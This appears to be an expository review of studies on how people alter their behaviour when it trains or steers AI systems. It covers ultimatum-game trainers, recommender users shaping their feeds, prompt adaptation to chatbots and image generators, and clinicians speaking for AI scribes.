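An AI trained on ordinary behavior would offer $4, and one trained on the adapted choices would offer $5. With someone who behaves normally, the second AI earns $4.90 on average instead of the $5.40 it could have earned by offering $4. The person's average rises from $3.60 to $4.90, and fewer deals fail. The adapted choices were misleading as training data for maximizing the AI's earnings, but the trainers got what they seem to have wanted.

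In the first experiment, trainers accepted $4 offers as often as the control group did. If acceptance of $4 returned to 90%, this AI would still offer $4, and the trainers who had turned down $1, $2 and $3 would have given up money without changing its behavior. Too few trainers might also adapt to change what the AI offers. If only some people read the consent notice and adapted as in the table, the AI would switch to $5 only if more than 55% of the data came from them.

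Which choices affect the AI depends on its learning rule. An AI that made the smallest offer most people accept would offer $3 after training on the ordinary choices and $4 after training on the adapted ones, even if people accepted $4 just as often in both cases. Participants did not know which rule the AI would use. Treiman and colleagues expect people would adapt to the rule if they knew it, for example by rejecting more offers from an AI that aimed to maximize its own earnings.

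The same adapted choices could hurt ordinary people if the AI were the responder. If it copied the acceptance rates in the table, a person who offered it $3 would get a deal 40% of the time instead of 60%, and would keep $2.80 on average instead of $4.20. Anyone the AI was bargaining for would get $1.20 on average instead of $1.80. A higher standard of fairness protects people from low offers by an AI proposer, but when an AI responder applies that standard, each offer it rejects leaves both sides with less.

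The AI could also make a mistake if it tries to infer what people want. Under the standard choice formula, a 60% acceptance rate means that $3 is worth 0.41 points more than nothing. A 40% rate means that it is worth 0.41 points less than nothing, so the AI would conclude that people prefer no money to $3. But the trainers may only have meant that an AI should not offer so little. The formula has a single number for how much a person values an offer, so it can't separate their opinion of the money from their opinion of what an AI should offer.

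### Ordinary behavior or norms

In the experiments, people bargained differently when they knew their choices would train an AI, so those choices are a biased record of how people behave otherwise. A developer who wants to predict which offers ordinary customers will accept should correct for this bias when training on them.

Several results suggest that the choices are better evidence of the norms people want an AI to follow, though this is less certain. In the first experiment, trainers rejected more unfair offers but not more fair ones. They rejected unfair offers even when only other people would encounter the AI, and did so again in the 2025 experiments, when accepting would have paid more. We would expect these choices if people were using them to show how an AI should bargain.

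But a person who was merely quicker to take offense would behave the same way. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and the results from the variant in which nobody would meet the AI fit an instinctive reaction at least as well as a wish to set a norm. The stakes were also low, and people who will pay 5 cents to uphold a norm might not pay $50.

Ordinary behavior is also hard to define as a target. Responders in the control group rejected unfair offers too, so their choices already reflected a view of fairness. Behavior can depend on who makes the offer. Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference between offers from an AI and offers from a person, but most earlier studies they cite found that people accepted more unfair offers from a computer. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people who faced an AI partner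 made decisions that lowered payoffs in all five games tested, including the ultimatum game. A developer who wanted to record normal behavior toward an AI would have to decide which of these situations counts as normal.

Asking people is a more direct way to learn about norms. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes an economic game to participants and has them judge whether each available action is socially appropriate, which it defines as what most people agree is the "correct" or "ethical" thing to do. Participants give up no money by answering, and survey researchers would point out that the wording of the question can affect the answers. But this method separates judging what is right from deciding whether to take the money. If the offers that trainers reject were also the ones they call inappropriate for an AI to make, the case for treating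 their choices as norms would be much stronger.

Even then, the norms would belong to the people who supplied the data. Everyone in the ultimatum game has a similar idea of a fair split, but Treiman and colleagues point out that people disagree about fairness in decisions such as who should receive a donated kidney. Some people also train an AI toward norms that most others reject. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Others may stop contributing altogether. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) raise this possibility in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, a study of contributors to the photo site Unsplash whose work became training data for commercial AI. Players in the ultimatum game could only accept or reject an offer, and the researchers could count every rejection,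 but people who withhold their work leave no example of their objection for the AI to learn from.

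## Recommender users who act to shape their feed

A listener skips a song they enjoy on a music service because playing it to the end might fill their feed with similar songs. A *recommender system*, the software that picks songs, videos or posts for each user, would probably record the skip as a sign of dislike. The listener is reacting to the algorithm as well as the song, but platforms commonly assume that a like, a skip or a long view reflects the content alone. Under that assumption, a person would react to the same song in the same way whatever algorithm had chosen it. Like the bargainers who gave up money to teach an AI fairness, the listener gives up a song they enjoy now to influence what the system recommends later.

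Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested how common it is for users to act to shape their feed. They contrast a naive user, who does whatever is most enjoyable in the moment, with a strategic one, who also considers what the platform will show next. A naive user's behavior does not depend on how they think the algorithm works or whether they expect recommendations later. Researchers can therefore look for strategization without knowing what users like, by changing only those two beliefs.

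### A music player with random songs

Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed data from 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Half the participants read that the study was testing an algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that the study aimed to learn what music people in general like.

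All participants first listened for five minutes as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another group that it would give more weight to how long people spent on each song. They gave a third group no information.

The player actually chose songs at random throughout both sessions, so nothing participants did could change what they heard. On a real service, likes affect which songs come later, so a rise in likes could mean that a user is steering the algorithm or that the songs have improved. The researchers also assigned participants to groups at random, which spread people with different tastes across the groups. Systematic differences between the groups therefore had to come from what the researchers had told them, which let the experiment separate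 strategization from ordinary taste.

People told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average in the second session, about 80% more than the 6.4 rated by people told that listening time mattered. The group given no information fell in between, rating about three more songs than the listening-time group, although neither group's instructions mentioned likes. People seem to have already believed that music services pay attention to likes, and to have rated fewer songs when they learned that something else counted.

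The evidence on listening time is weaker. People who use listening time to shape their recommendations should stay longer on songs they like and leave the others quickly, so their listening times would vary more. Times did vary more in the listening-time group, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Expecting recommendations also changed what people did. Those who expected them rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on controls such as pause and back. They spent less time on each song (p = 0.006). They seem to have sacrificed some listening to give the algorithm feedback on more songs and get better recommendations later.

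Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, and that no description mentioned the extra clicks. This defense is stronger for the effect of expecting recommendations than for the effect of being told about the algorithm. If people rated more songs to improve their own recommendations, being told about the algorithm should have had the largest effect on those who expected to receive them. The study found no clear sign of this. Some people may have treated "the algorithm pays attention to likes" as an instruction, or wanted to help the researchers learn.

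The effect of expecting recommendations is better evidence of planning, though people may also pay more attention when a system is learning about them personally. The effect was larger among people with more to gain. Those who used music recommenders more than once a week rated 4.7 more songs when they expected recommendations, while everyone else rated 1.5 more (p = 0.03). People over 35 also changed their behavior, but younger people relied more on fast skips.

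### What people say they do

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it on the platforms they use. About 47% described definite strategizing, 28% described none and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and the standard deviation for the 47% figure was 19 percentage points. The question also included examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up to see similar ones, which may have prompted people to report the same habits.

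Participants had different motives. One hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and wanted more punk. Another kept several YouTube accounts so that links from friends would not affect their recommendations. A third clicked "like" on videos they didn't enjoy and "dislike" on videos they did, so that YouTube would not pigeonhole them. The first participant's thumbs-up misrepresented their opinion of the song but still reflected their interest in punk, while the third was trying to make their feedback useless.

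*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which mainly tests how well AI simulations of people match the real people, also surveyed 591 people about TikTok and Netflix. Just over half of users (53% on TikTok and 54% on Netflix) said they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to see more or less of similar content. When they saw something they did not want to see again, 51% of TikTok users and 31% of Netflix users said they scrolled past it faster than they otherwise would or changed how they interacted with other content.

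Much of this behavior is not deceptive. Many people would say that a thumbs-up is supposed to mean "more like this". A thumbs-up given for that reason misinforms the platform only if the platform takes it to mean that the person enjoyed that particular video.

### A game between users and the platform

Steering a feed would be a private matter if the platform learned about each person separately. But a platform interprets a new user's behavior by comparing it with other people's, so one group's strategy can change how the platform treats everyone. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, modeled this as a *signaling game*, in which one side has private information and acts to convey it to the other. The game has three steps:

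1. The platform commits to a rule that turns a viewing record into a feed.
2. New users go through a *cold start*, a period when the platform knows little about them and shows them a mixture of content. They know the rule and choose what to watch.
3. The platform applies its rule and gives each user a feed.

In the model, the platform and its users have the same goal, which is for users to see what they enjoy. Any harm therefore comes from the signaling and not from a platform that puts profit first.

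In an invented example, a video service has 600 sports fans and 400 birdwatchers, and shows each of them two comedy clips during the cold start. Sports fans enjoy 90% of comedy clips and birdwatchers enjoy 50%. Watching a clip is worth 1 point if the user enjoys it and −1 if not, and skipping it is worth 0. Afterward, a feed that matches the user's main interest is worth 10 points, and the wrong feed is worth 0.

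If everyone watches only what they enjoy, the platform sees the following.

| Clips watched | Sports fans | Birdwatchers | Best feed to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100 | Birds |
| 1 | 108 | 200 | Birds |
| 2 | 486 | 100 | Sports |

The platform gives 214 people the wrong feed. A birdwatcher who enjoyed both clips gets sports, but could have gotten birds by skipping one, losing 1 point but gaining 10. A sports fan who disliked a clip could watch it anyway to avoid getting birds. Once users know the rule, all the sports fans watch both clips and all the birdwatchers skip at least one, so everyone gets the right feed.

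The viewing record is now less accurate about comedy. Sports fans appear to like all comedy instead of 90% of it, and birdwatchers appear to like 37.5% instead of 50%. Haupt and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where users exaggerate what sets them apart from other groups.

If the birdwatchers become more cautious and skip both clips, anyone who watches even one looks like a sports fan. A platform that takes the record at face value will then offer birds only to people who watched nothing. A birdwatcher who went back to watching one clip while the others still skipped both would get a sports feed. Sports fans benefit because they can now skip a clip they dislike without being mistaken for birdwatchers.

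| Behavior | Average for a sports fan | Average for a birdwatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone watches only what they enjoy | 9.90 | 8.50 |
| Sports fans watch both clips, birdwatchers skip at least one | 11.60 | 10.75 |
| Birdwatchers skip both clips | 11.79 | 10.00 |

In Haupt and colleagues' own example, the minority likewise gives up mainstream content it enjoys. It also watches everything in its own category, including items it dislikes, while the majority behaves normally. They prove that, with two types of users, each member of a group that distorts its viewing would do at least as well if the others in the group watched honestly. Unlike one person teaching one robot, a birdwatcher teaching the platform about themselves has to exaggerate more to be recognized when other birdwatchers exaggerate more.

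Haupt and colleagues conclude that strategizing can lower users' overall welfare. Their example compares strategizing with showing everyone mainstream content, not with honest viewing. Mainstream content works well there because both groups like it almost as much as their favorites. In the birdwatching example, both groups do better with either strategy than with honest viewing, because steering corrects the platform's sorting mistakes. The loss comes from the extra exaggeration and falls on the smaller group.

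### Remedies for the platform

A platform that expects users to adapt can choose its rule accordingly. In the example, it could commit to offering birds to anyone who skips at least one clip, and the birdwatchers could then safely watch the other. Haupt and colleagues prove that the best rule of this kind serves users at least as well as a rule that takes their behavior at face value. Finding it requires knowing people's real tastes, however, and a platform may have little data that strategizing has not already affected. They therefore propose three changes that need less information:

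- **Give minority tastes more weight.** The platform could treat the smaller group as larger than it appears in the data. Its members would not have to exaggerate as much, but more people from the majority would get the wrong feed.
- **Ignore some viewing and tell users so.** If comedy did not count, birdwatchers could watch it without risk. The platform would also lose whatever it could have learned from comedy, so its recommendations could get worse.
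- **Change what new users see.** A birdwatching clip would separate the two groups better than a comedy clip, with no need for anyone to pretend. But clips that divide people well are often ones that many of them dislike.

There is some evidence that the second change would affect behavior. Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 TikTok users, and around 30% said they would watch a wider range of content in a private mode that did not affect their feed. Some wanted to hide embarrassing interests, which has more to do with privacy than strategy, but others mentioned videos they would enjoy watching but did not want to "clog" their feed with.

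Haupt and colleagues also suggest relying on likes, follows and "show me less" buttons, because users can press these without giving up a video they want to watch. They argue that a platform can use such feedback without accounting for strategic behavior. But users can press these buttons strategically as easily as honestly, and the music experiment gives further reason to doubt the claim, because the number of likes and dislikes changed substantially with what people believed about the algorithm.

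In the model, users know the platform's rule exactly, whereas real users have to guess. In the TikTok survey, about 60% said they did something to shape their feed, but they had different theories about what worked. One person clicked on a video, left, clicked on it again and then searched for the topic, without knowing whether any of this had an effect.

### Acting on other people's feeds

Some users try to change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports on 100 people who were asked about steering their own feeds and other people's. Sixty-eight had interacted with something to get more of it in their own feed. Thirty-two had interacted with content, or avoided it, to affect other people's feeds. Of those 32, most who interacted with content wanted to promote creators or causes they supported, and one had liked, shared and saved a stranger's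 fundraising video so that more people would see it. Those who avoided content often wanted to stop harmful or misleading posts from spreading.

Users sometimes coordinate these efforts. TikTok users who believed the algorithm was suppressing books by marginalized authors encouraged one another to interact with those authors' content. Fedorova and colleagues asked when such a campaign can work.

Acting to shape a feed can work because many platforms predict one person's tastes from the behavior of similar people, a method called *collaborative filtering*. Fedorova and colleagues model this with a large table of ratings that has a row for each user and a column for each item. The platform cannot learn every entry, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the table. A pattern's strength is its *singular value*. For a group of people who all like the same book and nothing else, this is the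 square root of the sum of their squared ratings.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 popular books have 100 fans each, and a niche book has nine. Each fan rates their one favorite book 1 and every other book 0. Each popular book then has a strength of √100 = 10, and the niche book √9 = 3. If the platform discards anything with a strength of 5 or less, it learns nothing about the niche book, even though nobody rated it badly, and the book's nine fans get popular books they do not want.

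Now four fans of each popular book, 400 people in all, agree to rate the niche book 0.5. Its ratings have a combined strength of √(9 + 400 × 0.25), or about 10.4. The campaigners' ratings of their own favorites overlap with this pattern, but the weakest pattern in the table still has a strength of about 9.2. The platform now keeps every pattern and recommends the niche book to its fans. It still recommends the campaigners' own favorites to them, because they rated those higher. If they had rated the niche book above 1, the platform would have recommended it to them as well.

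The paper's main result is a set of conditions under which such a campaign helps the chosen item's fans without making anyone's recommendations worse. There must be enough campaigners, and their ratings of the item must be high enough for the platform to detect but lower than their ratings of their own favorites. Fans of other niche items may still get recommendations they do not like.

The platform can benefit too, even if the campaigners see themselves as protesting against it. Its recommendations become more accurate, and if it earns money from engagement, it also profits from the 400 extra interactions. A platform that sells advertising has little reason to discourage the campaign, even though those interactions do not reflect what the campaigners enjoy.

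Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea with data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep virtual bookshelves. They trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 users to pick two of four young-adult books for each reader. They then altered the data to simulate 80% of the readers of the most popular books joining a campaign for ten niche titles. Recommendations rose sharply for readers who had actually shelved one of those titles. The share of such readers who were recommended Edwidge Danticat's book rose from 7% to 93%, and the share for K.A. Holt's rose from 58% to 96%.

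Each title had only 10 to 26 test readers, and real campaigns are unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers. The test also included only people who wanted the niche books, so a model that recommended those books to everyone would have scored just as well. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the measure counted a recommendation as successful if at least one of the two books was right, which guessing would achieve 83% of the time.

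### What the platform can misread

When a listener skips a song they enjoy, the skip is a better guide to the feed they want than to their opinion of the song. If the platform plays fewer songs like it, the listener may get what they wanted, but it would be a mistake to also remove the song from a playlist of their favorites, because they still enjoy it.

Even if the skip is read as a request, it may become outdated. The listener skipped because they expected this algorithm to overreact. If the platform switched to an algorithm that offered more variety, they would have no reason to skip, but their old skips would still be in the training data. The same problem arose in the steering game, where people whose goals hadn't changed behaved differently when the machine responded differently.

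Retraining can increase the error. In the birdwatching example, the recorded share of comedy that birdwatchers enjoy falls from 50% to 37.5%, then to zero if they skip both clips. A platform that later used this record to add variety to their feeds would leave out comedy, although they enjoy half of it.

Comparisons between algorithms can go wrong for a similar reason. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tests a new algorithm and finds that users press "like" more often. The platform would normally conclude that users prefer the new recommendations, but they might like them less and be pressing the button more often to push the algorithm toward something else. Likes from a coordinated campaign are even harder to interpret, because they may reflect neither what the campaigners enjoyed nor what they want in their own feeds.

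None of these studies measured whether steering gave real users better feeds, a question that Cen and colleagues leave to future work. The punk fan could have been right about how the algorithm generalizes, or could have ended up with more songs like the one they hated. Platforms could reduce the guesswork by letting people say separately whether they enjoyed something and whether they want more of it. There is some demand for such controls. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* offered TikTok and Netflix users a menu of ways to control their recommendations, and users chose about two on average.

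## How people write to chatbots and speak for medical scribes

A chatbot user can complain that an answer was too long or missed the point, while a listener who skips a song can't tell the music service why. Developers can train later models on these complaints. But people mainly write to a chatbot to get something done, and they may learn to word their messages to suit a particular model. Their messages would then reflect that model's quirks as well as what they want. In experiments, people adapt their wording when they have a clear goal and keep trying to reach it, but records of everyday use show much less change.

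### Describing a picture to two image models

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,750 people wrote nearly 37,000 prompts for image generators. In December 2023, participants tried to reproduce a given picture. In mid-2025, new participants designed logos for invented organizations, such as a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. Each person had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth.

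The researchers randomly gave people either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. Neither model remembered earlier prompts or learned from them, so only the people could adapt. In both tasks, people using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about a quarter longer and were more likely to refine their last prompt than to start again. The extra words probably described the image, since nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the text for both models.

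DALL-E 3's users also got better images. To find out how much of this gain came from their prompts, Jahani and colleagues first ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. Because the prompts were the same, any improvement had to come from the model. They then measured the effect of the prompts by comparing those images with the ones DALL-E 3 had made from prompts written for it.

| Source of the gain | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
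|---|---|---|
| Better model, same prompts | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.748 (93%) |
| Adapted prompts | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.058 (7%) |
| Total | 0.0164 | 0.808 |

The numbers for copying are differences in similarity to the target, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Adapted prompts accounted for about half of the gain, but this is a rough estimate, since the p-value of 0.024 implies a range of about 0.001 to 0.015 for their contribution. The same prompts brought no significant improvement on DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only with a model that could use it.

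The logo scores use the same choice formula as RLHF, and a gap of 0.808 means the typical DALL-E 3 logo would win about 69% of comparisons with the typical DALL-E 2 logo. Adapted prompts made no significant difference here, although people had lengthened them just as much. Jahani and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant difference to the open-ended task, which had no fixed target.

The logo scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit. An AI judge picked the logo that better met the client's brief, because human raters disagreed too much to provide a stable score. The judge had no information about what each participant was trying to make, so someone who learned to describe the particular pine tree they had in mind would get no credit for it. In the copying task, the target picture set the same goal for everyone.

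A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. In the copying task, this removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, apparently because GPT-4 often added details that did not match the target. It made no significant difference to the logos. Hidden rewriting also makes it harder to tell from saved data what people wanted, since a developer who saved only the users' prompts would be pairing them with images made from different words.

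### Habits in everyday use

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) looked for adaptation in 139,535 conversations from 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models.

The researchers used only the first message of each conversation and separated the request itself, such as "write a Python program", from the wording around it, such as "please" or "I need". They then used software to measure how similar each user's requests and phrasings were over time. Among the 2,032 long-term users, the average number of different kinds closely followed these formulas:

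kinds of request = 0.645 × conversations + 0.898

kinds of phrasing = 1.004 × log(conversations + 0.768) + 0.450

The formulas give about four kinds of request and two kinds of phrasing after five conversations, and about 14 kinds of request but only three or four kinds of phrasing after 20. People kept finding new uses for the chatbot while asking in much the same ways. Different users did not settle on the same phrasings, so they do not seem to have been discovering one best way to write a prompt.

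People tended to keep their early wording. Those who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues suggest that early attempts shape later habits, but polite people would write "please" both early and late anyway. The study's statistical model allows for differences between users, but each user has only one set of early conversations, so the effect of those conversations is hard to separate from existing habits. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the logs cannot establish causes.

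Switching to a new model disrupted users' habits. Among 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first messages to GPT-4 differed from their last messages to GPT-3.5 about as much as a new user's early messages differ from one another.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found similar stability in a more mainstream product. They followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024, measuring sentence length, the types of tasks people brought and task completion. Over an individual's history, sentence length rose by 6% to 10% and task completion by at most 2%. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large.

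Average behavior changed more than individual users did because new users arrived with different habits. If 1,000 people who write 14-word sentences join 1,000 who write 10-word sentences, the average rises from 10 to 12 words, although nobody has changed. Hicke and Tomlinson found that, from the start, people who joined Copilot later behaved differently from earlier users. Frequent users also differed from occasional ones early on, so practice does not explain most of the gap between them. Individual users could still have changed in opposite directions, which would cancel out in the averages.

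### Why the experiments and the logs disagree

Participants in the image experiment tried at least ten times to reach one goal, could compare each result with the target, and stood to triple their pay. Someone who asks a chatbot for an email and gets a usable one has little reason to rephrase the request.

Zhu and colleagues' method would also have missed much of the adaptation in the experiment. If a person adds "with a red door on the left" to a prompt, the method treats those words as part of the request, not the phrasing. It also leaves out every message after the first, and people usually correct a poor answer in those later messages. A user could therefore settle on a few phrasings while still learning how much detail a model needs.

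Jahani and colleagues compared two groups that each learned to use one model, so nobody in the experiment switched models. A person used to DALL-E 2 might keep writing short prompts for DALL-E 3 and get only the part of the gain that requires no adaptation. The 246 people who moved to GPT-4 give some reason to expect that people experiment again after an upgrade, but they had chosen to try the new model and may have been unusually curious.

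Both sets of logs are more than two years old and cover a time when many people were new to chatbots. They are good evidence that habits can form quickly, but weaker evidence of people's current habits.

### Less polite to machines, but just as informative

People write to chatbots differently from how they write to other people. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) used data from Amazon's researchers to compare messages sent to human agents with messages sent to chatbots. An AI model graded each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness, 5.3% higher on grammar and 1.4% higher on variety of vocabulary, but they were no more informative, clear or emotional. Users seem to write less politely to chatbots without leaving out necessary information.

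This matters to a company that trains a chatbot on old conversations between customers and staff. Zhang and Yu trained a small language model to identify from a person's opening message what they wanted, using 13,000 messages written to human agents, and tested it on 1,357 messages written to chatbots. They then had another AI model rewrite the training messages in a curt style and a very polite one. In their example of the curt style, a courteous request for help with a trip to Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?"

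| Training messages | Change in accuracy on messages to chatbots |
|---|---|
| Curt rewrites only | −2.6% |
| Polite rewrites only | −1.8% |
| Originals and both kinds of rewrite | +2.9% |

Zhang and Yu concluded that the model benefited from seeing varied styles. The combined set was also three times as large, so the extra data may have helped too. The curt rewrites were a poor imitation of how people write to chatbots, because they lowered the vocabulary score by 12.8% when the real difference was about 1.4%. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about whether training on real messages to chatbots would help.

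Zhang and Yu also tried rewriting each chatbot message to resemble one written to a person, without changing the model. Accuracy fell by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting removed clues about what the user wanted. The hidden rewriting of image prompts had caused a similar problem.

In one respect, people seem to treat chatbots much as they treat each other. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how often speakers pick up each other's words:

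matching = P(reply uses a word, given that the previous message did) − P(reply uses it)

The matching score measures how much more often someone uses a word when replying to a message that contains it than in their replies overall. If a user writes "plan" in 20% of all replies but in 34% of replies to messages that contain it, the score is 0.14. WildChat users scored 0.141 for common nouns, slightly above the 0.103 to 0.132 in two collections of conversations between people. Their score for small grammatical words, such as pronouns and prepositions, was within the human range. ChatGPT matched its users' nouns far more, scoring 0.442.

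These results are compatible with Zhang and Yu's, since a user can leave out "please" and still adopt the chatbot's nouns. The conversations between people covered everyday English and technical support, so differences in subject matter could have affected the comparison. *Human Alignment* (Tanguy, Janssens and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that people adjust to chatbots in some settings. In a game where two partners try to arrive at the same word, people changed their strategy when their partner was a language model, whether or not they knew it was one.

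Because users match a chatbot's wording, some of the vocabulary a developer sees in their messages comes from the model. If a chatbot keeps offering "a structured plan" and the user starts asking for one, the phrase may reflect the chatbot's habits more than the user's taste.

### Turning a complaint into a training example

Developers can train a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but users' follow-up messages often show what was good or bad about an answer, which a rating does not.

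In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to learn from these messages. They first had an AI model sort the user messages in WildChat. In about 26.5% of them, users asked for another attempt and gave some guidance, such as a correction or a request for more detail. Users expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%, so a system that learned only from praise would have little data.

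Their method turns a follow-up into a comparison in four steps:

1. A user gets an answer and replies that it needs more statistics.
2. The model rewrites its original answer to include them.
3. A reward model scores both versions, and the software discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower. It also removes pairs of low overall quality.
4. Training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely.

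The last step uses *direct preference optimization*, which applies the standard choice formula without training a separate reward model on the comparisons. Each answer gets a score from the language model itself:

score = β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

β is a setting that controls how sharply the model learns from each pair. If training has doubled the probability of the rewrite and halved that of the original, the rewrite is ahead by β × log 4. The algorithm penalizes the model when the rewrite is behind or only slightly ahead. The model also receives a short description of the user's preferences, which an AI writes from that person's past conversations.

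An AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 54.9% of the time, up from 31.3% before training. Ten human evaluators chose the trained model over the starting model in 72.6% of comparisons.

However, the original user never sees the rewrite. The training data record the user as preferring it, although the user only asked for a change. The quality filter adds another judgment that isn't the user's. In the researchers' tests, the method gained 23.4 points over the starting model with the filter, but only 2.5 without it. Jin and colleagues say the filter is needed because people write poor prompts, contradict themselves or give harmful feedback. But a reward model that prefers conventional answers could also remove a sincere request for something unusual, which would make the feedback easier to interpret but less faithful to what users wanted.

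Another problem with the experiment is that Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from Llama, the model they were training. A person who complained that ChatGPT had been too brief could appear to be complaining about a long answer from Llama. The same problem could arise whenever developers reuse old conversations to train a different model, because the users were responding to the original model's answers.

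Many requests receive no follow-up. For each of these, Jin and colleagues generated 64 answers and used a reward model to score them based on the description of the user. They treated the highest-scoring answer as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. This provides much more training data, but it relies on the description being accurate.

Jin and colleagues expect people to give more written feedback once they know that models learn from it, but they did not test this. In the bargaining experiments, a notice about AI training made little difference to the many people who skipped it. Chatbot users who read such a notice might exaggerate their complaints to shape the model, as some users of recommender systems do to shape their feeds.

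### What habits and heavy users do to the data

A description of a user built from past conversations can record a habit as a preference. One WildChat user whom Zhu and colleagues describe began adding "simple words only" and a word limit to quite different requests. This person may like short, simple answers, or may have started adding the instructions because an early model rambled and kept them after the problem was gone. In the second case, the model would learn to write briefly for someone who might now prefer more detail.

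The way people address chatbots could also mislead systems that learn from them. Jin and colleagues used AI to write descriptions of a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, which listed 84.5% as preferring serious, formal answers and 4.9% as preferring casual, friendly ones. Some users probably do want formality, but others may have written to the chatbot as they would to a tool, without meaning to indicate how it should answer. Asking a sample of them how they want it to answer would help to tell the two groups apart.

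Settled habits also leave gaps in the data. People may send no corrections because they have found a phrasing that works, or because they expect mediocre answers and have stopped complaining. The absence of a correction is therefore weak evidence that an answer was good.

The people who do appear in the logs may be unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot. Creative writing made up 21.6% on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot, while travel made up 0.6% and 3.2%. WildChat also contains many near-identical prompts that look automated. Hicke and Tomlinson identified WildChat's users by internet address, which can combine several people or split one person into several, but this does not affect the overall mix of topics.

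Jin and colleagues narrowed the group further by keeping only users with enough history and meaningful feedback. A model trained on conversations from 1,268 people did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from ten people. But adding more programmers would not show a developer what travelers want. A representative sample can also go out of date as newcomers arrive, even if the people already in it don't change.

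### Doctors who speak for the software

Some people change what they say aloud so that an AI system can record it. An *AI scribe* listens to a medical appointment and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then edits and signs. Doctors used to type their findings after examining a patient, but a scribe that works from sound can only record findings that someone says aloud.

In KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, primary care doctor Dina Capalongo describes saying aloud each step of an examination and its result. When listening to the artery under a patient's jaw, for example, Capalongo might say there is no "bruit", a sound that can indicate a narrowed artery. Some patients liked this and said they had never known why doctors listened there.

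Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a colorectal surgeon, said that when a doctor speaks findings aloud for the scribe during an uncomfortable examination, a frightened patient may hear terms they don't understand or findings that worry them. She called this insensitive and prefers to remember such findings and record them after the visit. The two doctors' accounts do not establish how often patients are upset, but they show that words chosen for the software also reach the patient, who may need to hear something else.

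### What doctors' edits can teach

Doctors give the scribe's developers feedback when they correct its drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares 71,173 sections of notes drafted by Abridge, a commercial scribe, with the versions that 241 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine finalized between December 2023 and April 2025.

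The researchers expected clinicians to replace everyday terms with medical ones, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension", but such swaps accounted for only about 1% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted. Clinicians mostly shortened the notes. Everyday terms fell by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1%, so clinical terms made up about 54% of the total both before and after editing. Cho and colleagues describe a consistent shift toward clinical language, but these totals fit general trimming better.

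Clinicians also varied widely in how much they edited. Of the 207 with enough notes to classify, 28 made far heavier changes than most, and four left the counted terms unchanged in every section. A model trained on all the edits equally would learn disproportionately from the heavy editors. The edits also don't record why a clinician removed a phrase, which may have seemed false, too wordy, or risky for billing or legal reasons.

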